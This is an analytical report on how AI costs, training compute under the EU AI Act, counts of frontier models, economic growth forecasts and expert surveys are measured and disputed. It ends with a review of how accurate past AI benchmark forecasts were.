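Even the price per token requires a convention, because developers charge different rates for new input, input already stored on their servers (cached input), and output. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of running AI agents on programming tasks at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. In runs at the lowest reasoning effort, output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost, while cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost. Analysts often publish a blended price, which might assume three input tokens for every output token. If all the input is priced as new, that blended price would be almost six times the average cost per token in these runs.

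*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that token prices can also change which of two tasks is more expensive. For example, a task with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs more than a task with 2,000 of each if output tokens are five times the price of input tokens, but less if they are ten times the price.

One way round this is to measure what it costs to reach a given score on a benchmark. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest listed prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted

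log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

where logit(score) is ln[score ÷ (1 − score)], which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c gives the change in price over time for a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues restricted the main analysis to models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For those models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science questions and competition mathematics. The rate for software engineering looked similar but was much less certain, with only 21 data points.

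An earlier Epoch analysis found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figure is lower. Newer models use more tokens to reach an answer, so the cost of an answer falls more slowly than the price per token. Their analysis also leaves out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and includes almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

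The estimated rate of price decline depends on which models the analysis includes. When it includes every model in the data, the price falls only about half as fast. The rate also varies with model ability. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A forecaster could cite either figure as the rate at which AI gets cheaper.

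Over the same period, the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and did more reasoning. This is compatible with a fall in the cost of a fixed level of ability. A company that needs today's level of performance can expect its costs to fall, but one that always buys the best model should expect them to rise.

### Price per token across the whole market

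Statistical agencies usually track software prices by following each product over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied this method to AI models and found that prices per token fell by 0.07 log points a year, or about 7%, between January 2025 and July 2026. The method misses most of the improvement because developers tend to release a better model at a similar price instead of cutting the old one's price.

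Zhu therefore also built an index that holds capability constant. For each window of months, Zhu regressed the logarithm of each model's price on its estimated capability and the month. The estimated changes between months show how prices moved for models of equal capability. This index fell by 0.51 log points, or about 40%, a year.

That fall is still much slower than the one Gundlach and colleagues found, mainly because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while theirs follows the cheapest ways to reach a given score. Epoch AI finds an even faster fall, 13-fold a year, by using the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each level of performance. The table shows when a forecast based on each rate would have a price reach a hundredth of its current level.

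| What the price series follows | Change in a year | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own list price (Zhu) | down 7% | 66 years |
| Price per token at equal capability, whole market (Zhu) | down 40% | 9 years |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score, best-value models (Gundlach and colleagues) | down 5- to 10-fold | 2–3 years |
| Cheapest route to a fixed level of performance (Epoch AI) | down 13-fold | under 2 years |
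| Running the newest frontier models (Gundlach and colleagues) | up 3- to 18-fold | never |

These rates don't justify projections decades ahead, and Zhu warns that the index can't be used to forecast later months. Two of the index's 18 monthly changes account for half of its total fall, and starting one month later lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

The choice of benchmarks also affects estimated price trends. Zhu's capability estimates combine 64 benchmarks, ten of which link older models to newer ones. Six of those ten showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but slowed the estimated annual price decline by 0.40 and 0.51 log points under two of Zhu's methods for handling measurement error. A price index depends on how far apart models are in capability as well as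 on their order. The usual reassurance that a leaderboard barely changes without a suspect benchmark therefore doesn't show that a price trend built on that benchmark is reliable.

### A task price that rises or falls

For buyers of finished work, price per completed task is the most relevant unit, but it is also the hardest to measure. Zhu multiplied each model's price per token by the number of output tokens it used on a standard set of tasks. In the first version of the paper, the price per token kept falling, but the price per task appeared to have stopped falling and may have begun to rise, because reasoning models used more tokens.

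That result depended on the window, the number of consecutive months in each regression. A window has to fill up before it produces its first price change, so a longer one also starts the series later. The revised paper gives these annual changes in the price per task, all ending in July 2026:

| Method | Series begins | Change in log points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression over all months | April 2025 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
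| 7-month window | September 2025 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month window | March 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The 7-month window implies that the price of a task more than doubles in a year, while the 13-month window implies a fall of about 38%. Every interval includes zero, so the data can't distinguish a rise from a fall, and Zhu has withdrawn the original claim. The main problem is that the source measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months as if no model's token use had changed.

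The main method in Zhu's study used a 13-month window, but this left only five monthly price changes for the comparison between tasks and tokens. A rule stated in advance required at least twelve, so Zhu used a seven-month window for that comparison. The rule prevented Zhu from choosing a window because it showed a rise, but couldn't make up for token counts that nobody had collected.

The revision also corrected the estimated fall in the price per token, which the first version had put at 0.73 log points a year. Zhu found that the drop in the final month, August 2026, came from a change in the source of the prices. Among 203 models priced in both July and August, the median price hadn't changed. Ending the series in July reduced the estimate to 0.51 log points a year.

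### How the European Union counts training compute

Compute figures depend on counting conventions, as cost figures do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured in 8-bit operations, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second estimate also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which brings additional legal duties. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that also set an indicative compute threshold for what counts as a general-purpose model. The draft had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts. The final threshold is 10²³ FLOP, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose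 AI models under the AI Act* (2025), and the model must also be able to generate language, images or video.

Under the EU guidelines, providers have to count the compute that contributes to updating the model's parameters. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists initial training on large amounts of data, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as compute that counts. By that description, an abandoned experiment that contributes nothing to the final model appears not to count. DeepSeek likewise left experiments out of its dollar figure.

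Providers can choose between two methods to estimate training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed achieved (utilisation). The architecture method counts the operations that training requires, which for most language models is about six per parameter for each token of training data.

DeepSeek-V3 shows where the two can go wrong. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives

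6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is well below the systemic-risk threshold. Somebody who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵, well above it. For the hardware method, 2.788 million hours at an H100's 16-bit peak speed would come to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full utilisation. Epoch considers anything from 20% to 60% utilisation plausible for large runs. That range puts the total anywhere between 2 and 6 × 10²⁴, so a provider using the hardware method needs to measure utilisation instead of assuming it.

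Estimates must be accurate to within 30%, and providers must keep records of how they made them, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If that allows an estimate 30% below the true value, a provider could report a run of up to 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP as below the threshold. This allowance is small by the standards of AI forecasting, equal to less than three months of growth if the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch expects. But a provider close to the threshold would still have some room to calculate the total both ways and submit the lower one.

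The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Its recitals note that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. A provider planning a run near the threshold therefore has to forecast the run's compute before training ends, using assumptions about chips, utilisation and duration.

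The threshold is a standardised starting point. A notified provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

### How many models cross the line

A regulator setting a compute threshold needs to know how many models the threshold will cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this number by estimating the total compute available for AI, taking the share that goes into training released models, and dividing that share among models of different sizes. Epoch started from the largest training run and projected how many models would be trained at each size below it. The two median forecasts for the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP start close together and then diverge.

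| Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 | about 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 | 80 |

The early agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning also take much of their estimate of compute growth from Dean's supplement to *AI 2027*. They give his forecast of 3.4-fold annual growth three times as much weight as the historical rate of 6.3-fold, and describe this weighting as subjective.

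One study's main forecast is that 165 models will exceed the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. Giving its two growth rates equal weight raises the figure to 195. Assuming that 70–90% of AI compute goes into training, as one Epoch AI model does, rather than 30–40%, raises it to 221. Using a different distribution for the largest run's share of training compute lowers it to 137. Epoch AI combines its assumptions into scenarios, which range from 61 to 528 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, with a median of 235.

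Any fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow, so Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest run. Their median projection is that 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing much more easily around this count than around one that keeps rising.

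This stability follows largely from the model's assumptions. Let C be the compute used to train all models in a year and L the share that goes to the largest run. In a typical case, models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 90% of C, and their average size is about L × C ÷ √10. Their number is then roughly

0.9C ÷ (LC ÷ √10) = 2.8 ÷ L

The number of models above a relative threshold stays flat however fast total training compute grows, because the total cancels out, as long as the largest run's share of it doesn't change systematically. If the largest run takes half of the year's training compute, there is room for about 6 such models. If it takes 5%, there is room for about 57. The actual count was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch projects 11 in 2030, but its slow and fast scenarios give 3 and 56, so a relative threshold could still leave a regulator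 with far too many staff or too few.

A moving threshold also releases models from regulation as the frontier advances, even though they are no less capable than before. Kumar and Manning note that the better choice depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

Forecasts also depend on what counts as a model. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. Only 156 of them met Epoch's criteria for notability, and 84 of those had specific compute estimates. Epoch also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another's model can become the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original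 training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A forecast that uses Epoch's definition could therefore miss models that the regulator has to deal with.

### Do counting rules reduce favourable reporting?

The price studies and threshold forecasts show that a common rule makes figures easier to compare. They do not test whether developers report less selectively once a rule applies. Testing that would require comparing reports from before and after the rule took effect, or from companies it does and does not cover.

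The EU's rule is more likely to work than a voluntary convention because the Commission can demand information and evaluate models itself. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025). But its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so any effect has had little time to show. The rule also covers FLOP, not cost, so a company can still advertise the rental price of the compute for its final training run as the cost of its model.

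*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the hardware method of estimating compute and a method based on parameters. It also discusses the need for standardised methods and the difficulty of verification. Verification probably matters more than standardisation for honesty, because a developer can follow a standard formula exactly and still enter a convenient figure for utilisation, which an outsider cannot check without the records.

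Disclosure has a mixed record in these examples. DeepSeek said what its figure excluded, but people still misused the figure. Epoch disclosed that it had cut its assumed investment in the largest run of 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario, because the original figure implied implausibly high electricity demand. It also disclosed that it chose one input to its fast scenario mainly to match an earlier forecast by its own staff. Epoch made both adjustments after seeing results. A rule against such adjustments would have kept the implausible electricity demand in the forecast, and because Epoch explained them, readers can at least undo them.

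If providers report selectively to stay under the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, unusually many estimates should fall just below it and unusually few just above. But the same pattern would appear if some developers kept their training runs small to avoid the duties, which they might. The Commission would have to check the estimates against hardware records to tell the two apart.

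## What remains disputed when every forecaster is given the same scenario

Counting rules make figures easier to compare, but forecasters who start from the same figures can still reach different conclusions. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy give some idea of how much they disagree. Several teams have put different inputs into the same formula, and economists, AI experts and others in a large survey received the same three descriptions of AI in 2030.

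### One formula, different inputs

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, by which a saving on some tasks raises productivity in proportion to those tasks' share of the economy:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to automate × average cost saving

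The first two inputs come from other researchers. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique, gives them as about 20% and 23%, so AI affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* puts the gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years, which implies an average cost saving of about 14.3%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.143 = 0.0066

In the April 2024 draft of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimated a gain of 0.71%, or less than 0.55% after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn because they depend on context and judgement.

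Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, apply Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence and estimate about 0.68 percentage points a year, or roughly 7% over ten years, which is ten times his estimate. The table shows the effect of raising each of Acemoglu's three inputs in turn to its highest possible value while keeping the other two unchanged.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Gain over ten years |
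|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| 100% of tasks exposed, up from 20% | 3.3% |
| 100% of exposed tasks profitable to automate, up from 23% | 2.9% |
| 100% cost saving, up from 14.3% | 4.6% |

No single input can account for the gap. If the cost saving stays at 14.3%, a 7% gain requires AI to affect nearly half of the economy's tasks. That would happen if, for example, 60% of tasks were exposed and firms could profitably automate 80% of those. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel's results depend on their assumptions about adoption and the share of tasks profitable to automate. So the number of tasks that firms automate probably explains more of the gap than the saving on each task.

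The profitable share is partly a deployment condition, since it depends on prices. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, and it could rise a good deal over ten years if AI keeps getting cheaper. It is unclear how much it would rise, because computing is only part of what a firm pays to automate a task.

Others have used the same framework. Anthropic's estimate is 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, against about 0.06 for Acemoglu, according to *AI Economics* (2026). Anthropic sells AI systems and benefits from high estimates, but Aghion and Bunel's figure is close to the bottom of Anthropic's range. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and projects that AI will make American GDP 1.5% higher by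 2035. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and fades once firms that can use AI have adopted it. Quoting only the peak year would make the effect look larger and more lasting than the full projection does.

*AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) traces the sharpest disagreements to the share of tasks, adoption, and complementary investment. Complementary investment is the money firms spend on new processes, training and software before AI pays off. It can lower measured productivity at first and raise it later, so dividing a ten-year gain by ten may misstate the growth rate in any given year.

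The formula's omissions are also disputed. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but excludes the most important channels. According to Karger and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up science could therefore accept all of Acemoglu's inputs and still reject his result.

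### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues tried to separate views about AI from views about the economy by giving every respondent the same scenarios for AI's capabilities in 2030.

The research team looked for economists through publications, conferences and the top 100 economics institutions, and for AI industry staff at companies with leading models or the most funding. Policy researchers came from American think tanks, superforecasters from the team's existing contacts, and members of the public from an online panel. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

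Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the study. Karger and colleagues describe the economists as "leading" in their summary, but only two came from the group of well-known economists, and 63% had never published in one of the top five economics journals. The sample was also younger and more European than the list of people invited. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented regions and levels of experience. This lowered the economists' median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, and their forecast of the share of adults working or looking for work from 58% to 55%. The lower growth forecast makes AI's effects look smaller, while the lower forecast for work makes them look larger, so the researchers don't seem to have chosen the weights to support a particular conclusion.

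Each scenario describes several kinds of ability.

| Ability by the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories that help people improve solar cells or fusion components | Years of research completed in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
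| Household robots | Load dishwashers in some homes, with occasional help | Load dishwashers in any American home, as fast as most people | Wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

A capability counts only if an AI system is as reliable at it as a human and the computing costs no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary for the same length of time. The scenarios do not specify how long adoption would take, so respondents had to judge that themselves.

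The slow scenario may already be outdated as a lower bound for software, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by February 2026, the survey's last month. But those tasks are tidier than most freelance work, and the time horizon doesn't include the scenario's conditions on cost and reliability.

Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was to be the one a panel of experts would most often choose as the best match at the end of 2030. Economists gave slow progress 39% on average, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. Before answering, respondents saw averages from an earlier expert panel, which expected 30% of the 2030 panel to choose slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. Seeing these averages may have made their probabilities more alike.

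### Growth under each scenario

The table gives economists' forecasts of average annual GDP growth in the United States. The ranges in brackets contain the middle half of the answers. In the unconditional forecasts, the economists used their own views of how AI will progress.

| Assumption about AI progress | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 2.5% (2.0–3.0) | 2.5% (2.0–3.0) |
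| Slow | 2.0% (1.5–2.2) | 2.0% (1.6–2.5) |
| Moderate | 2.6% (2.2–3.0) | 2.8% (2.2–3.3) |
| Rapid | 3.3% (2.9–4.5) | 3.5% (3.0–4.5) |

For 2025–2029, the middle half of economists' unconditional forecasts spans 1.0 percentage point. This range narrows to 0.7 points when everyone assumes slow progress and 0.8 when everyone assumes moderate progress, but widens to 1.6 when everyone assumes rapid progress. The shared assumption of rapid progress increased disagreement because the economists had to forecast a world further from anything they had data on.

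Assuming rapid rather than slow AI progress raises the median growth forecast by only 1.3 percentage points, less than the width of the middle range of forecasts within the rapid scenario alone. Even with AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist expects growth similar to that of some past decades. No group's median was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers have discussed.

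AI experts expected larger effects than economists did. Their median forecast for 2045–2049 was 3.0% unconditionally and 5.3% under rapid progress. The middle half of their rapid-progress forecasts ranged from 3.1% to 10%, so AI experts given the same scenario disagreed with each other by much more than their median differed from the economists'. Superforecasters' medians were 2.5% unconditionally and 4.0% under rapid progress.

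Individual respondents were also very uncertain. When asked to assume rapid progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in 2045–2049 would be below 1.0% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7.0%.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Karger and colleagues tested whether people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. They fitted a probability distribution to each respondent's low, middle and high forecasts, combined the distributions, and divided the variance into four parts. Two parts measure how uncertain individual forecasters are, and two measure how much forecasters differ from one another. The table gives the results for economists.

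| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster's uncertainty about effects within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Differences between forecasters about effects within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| A forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Differences between forecasters about scenario probabilities | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

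Disagreement among forecasters accounts for only 16.4% of the variance in the 2030 growth forecasts. About 98% of that disagreement concerns economic effects within a scenario, and about 2% concerns how likely each scenario is. Most of the remaining variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

The last row is so small partly because of how the calculation works. Disagreement about probabilities affects the growth forecast only in proportion to the difference in growth between scenarios:

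variance from differing probabilities = variance of p × (difference in average growth)²

where p is the probability that a forecaster gives to the rapid scenario. The published shares imply that p typically differs from the average by about 8 percentage points, while average growth is only about 1 point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. Multiplying the two gives a typical effect of just 0.08 points on the growth forecast. Views about growth within a scenario typically differ by about 0.6 points. If economists expected rapid AI progress to raise growth by 10 points instead of 1, the same disagreement about its probability would matter a great deal.

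The 2% figure is also too low as a measure of disagreement about AI's capabilities. Respondents gave low and high forecasts only for the unconditional and rapid cases, so the researchers had to treat slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. But economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was. A quarter of them gave it 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The decomposition counts any difference in growth forecasts that results from this as disagreement about economic effects. A rough calculation with all three scenarios, using the published medians and quartiles, suggests that 10–15% of the disagreement concerns capabilities, while most of it still concerns economic effects.

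Respondents may also have read the scenarios differently. Each scenario combines research, programming, creative work and robotics, so one economist may have imagined rapid progress in software and slow progress in robots while another imagined both advancing together. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it covers both AI that barely meets the description and AI that far exceeds it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge these problems but think their effect is small, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This suggests that respondents imagined a similar mix of abilities, but it is weaker evidence that they imagined AI going equally far beyond the threshold.

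Two other comparisons support the main result. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability had an unconditional growth forecast of 2.6% for 2025–2029, against 2.2% for the rest. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first group forecast 3.3% and the second 3.5%. The researchers also gave a shorter version of the survey to another expert panel in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% probability, up from 10% on the first panel, but the median unconditional growth forecast was still 2.5%. The panels had different members, so this isn't a clean test of how growth forecasts shift when people change their minds about AI.

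The result might not hold for people with more extreme views. The researchers capped growth at 10% in the combined distributions so that a few very high forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance, and they think their sample may miss the people in the AI industry who expect the fastest progress. Someone who expects AI to make the economy grow by 30% a year may disagree with these economists about both AI and economics. The survey also showed historical growth rates next to the questions, which could have moved forecasts closer to those rates.

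The team contacted experts whose answers looked inconsistent or unusual, for instance because more than 85% of participants expected AI to have the opposite effect. It told them they didn't have to change anything, and the revisions made little difference overall. Such checks catch typing errors but can also encourage people to conform, so a rule for standardising forecasts should require the original answers to be kept alongside the revised ones.

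### What the scenarios leave open

Economists gave several reasons for expecting modest growth even if AI advances quickly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population, trade wars and political instability could offset some of the gains. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles. Both groups' forecasts could be consistent with the scenarios, which specify what AI can do in a laboratory but not how soon a new material would reach factories.

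The scenarios' largest omission is adoption. In 2024, generative AI assisted roughly 3% of American work hours. For 2030, the median economist expected 8% under slow progress, 13% under moderate progress and 24% under rapid progress, even though the rapid scenario assumes that AI can outperform people at most tasks while being as cheap and reliable. For 2050 under rapid progress, economists expected 62% and superforecasters 33%, although both groups assumed the same technology.

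A rule could also fix a path for adoption, but forecasters would still disagree about how much growth a given level of AI use produces. The superforecasters expected much less use of AI in 2050 than the economists did, yet their median growth forecast under rapid progress was higher, at 4.0% compared with 3.5%. If the common adoption path were wrong, every forecast that used it would also share the same error.

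The effects on work were just as disputed. About a quarter of economists expected growth of at least 5% in 2025–2029 if progress was rapid. Their median forecast was that 47% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, against 58% among the other economists. Only 15 economists in the first group answered this question, so their median is imprecise. Even so, the first group was clearly imagining an economy in which AI replaces a large share of workers, while the others imagined one in which most people keep working.

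Karger and colleagues varied one deployment condition, government policy, by asking how growth would change under each of six policies. These included retraining for displaced workers, a universal basic income and a federal programme spending about $120 billion a year on AI. No policy changed the median economist's growth forecast for 2030 by more than 0.3 percentage points, with or without rapid AI progress. Disagreement about which of these policies a government will adopt therefore probably explains little of the spread in growth forecasts. However, none of the six was a ban or a strict limit on using AI, which could have a much larger effect.

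Wide disagreement is not evidence of bias. The respondents were paid for their time and could win prizes for well-argued explanations, but they were not paid more for a high or low growth forecast. Honest people with different views of how economies absorb technology could easily disagree this much, and the survey can't show which of them are accurate. A sponsor could still exploit the variation. If a rule required everyone to assume rapid progress, a sponsor who wanted a high number could comply and still hire an economist from the top quarter and publish a forecast of 4.5% or more.

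### When the wording changes the date

A common scenario also needs to be worded consistently. Karger and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would outperform humans at all tasks was 2047. The figure comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, but the short citation omits this condition.

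The condition rules out wars, disasters and anything else that might seriously interrupt research. Suppose a researcher gives AI a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2047 if science continues undisrupted, but also sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would delay it beyond that year. The researcher's unconditional probability is then 40%. The survey didn't ask how likely such a disruption was, so converting its 2047 date into an unconditional forecast requires an assumption about that likelihood.

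The survey also asked about automation in two ways. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it defined as high-level machine intelligence. The other asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the researchers call full automation of labour. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption by firms. The median dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years apart.

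Such a gap is hard to justify on any view of AI. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come very close. The word "occupation" may make people think of whole workplaces, with customers, colleagues and responsibility for mistakes, and "task" of something short and well defined. Respondents who imagined an occupation may also have considered obstacles to adoption, which the question excluded.

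Whatever the cause, the choice of wording moves the survey's median by more than the superforecasters' inputs did in Cotra's biological anchors model, where they moved the date by about four decades. A company could cite 2047 to raise money or 2116 to reassure workers, both from the same survey.

The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which the milestone would reach a stated probability, such as 50%, and others gave its probability by a stated year. In principle, both forms describe the same beliefs, but probabilities given for a fixed year tended to imply later dates. Grace and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer in their headline estimates, so even the 2047 figure depends partly on how many people received each version of the question.

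## How past AI forecasts turned out, and which forecasts get published

Enough shorter-term AI forecasts have come due to check whether forecasters are usually too optimistic, and on the whole they haven't been. Most underestimated test scores, spending and revenue. When they expected too much, it was more often about how people would use AI or react to it. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2047 can't be checked yet.

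### Test scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, whose forecasts Hadshar used to rerun two timeline models, asked 172 questions, and 38 have resolved. Four of those concern tests of AI systems: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exams (MMLU), reading comprehension (QuALITY), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability that participants had assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

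| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on advances in language models, so the forecasters' error is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

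The participants were too optimistic about two other technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The participants also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

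Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend rule. This gives some support for fixing an input by extrapolation, although the simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

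Forecasters have also overestimated progress on a benchmark. Machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the 2022 scores on MATH and MMLU were much higher than forecasters had expected, in the far right tail of their first predicted distributions. For 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median forecast of 76.3% for MATH, with a lower quartile of 70.7%. The best score was 69.6%, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*.

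The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results for benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
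| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because two errors happened to cancel. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the outcome, and the median from afterwards was about 10% above it.

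More recent forecasts have again been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert is probably underestimating progress by a wide margin. However, GPT-5.2 reached its score by solving 5 of 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so comparing individual scores overstates how much GPT-5.2 added to what AI systems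 could collectively do.

LEAP also asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest reported when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that experts expected over eight months had appeared within three weeks, though the comparison is imprecise because reasonable alternative curves can change an 80% horizon by a factor of two.

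### AI 2027, graded by its own team

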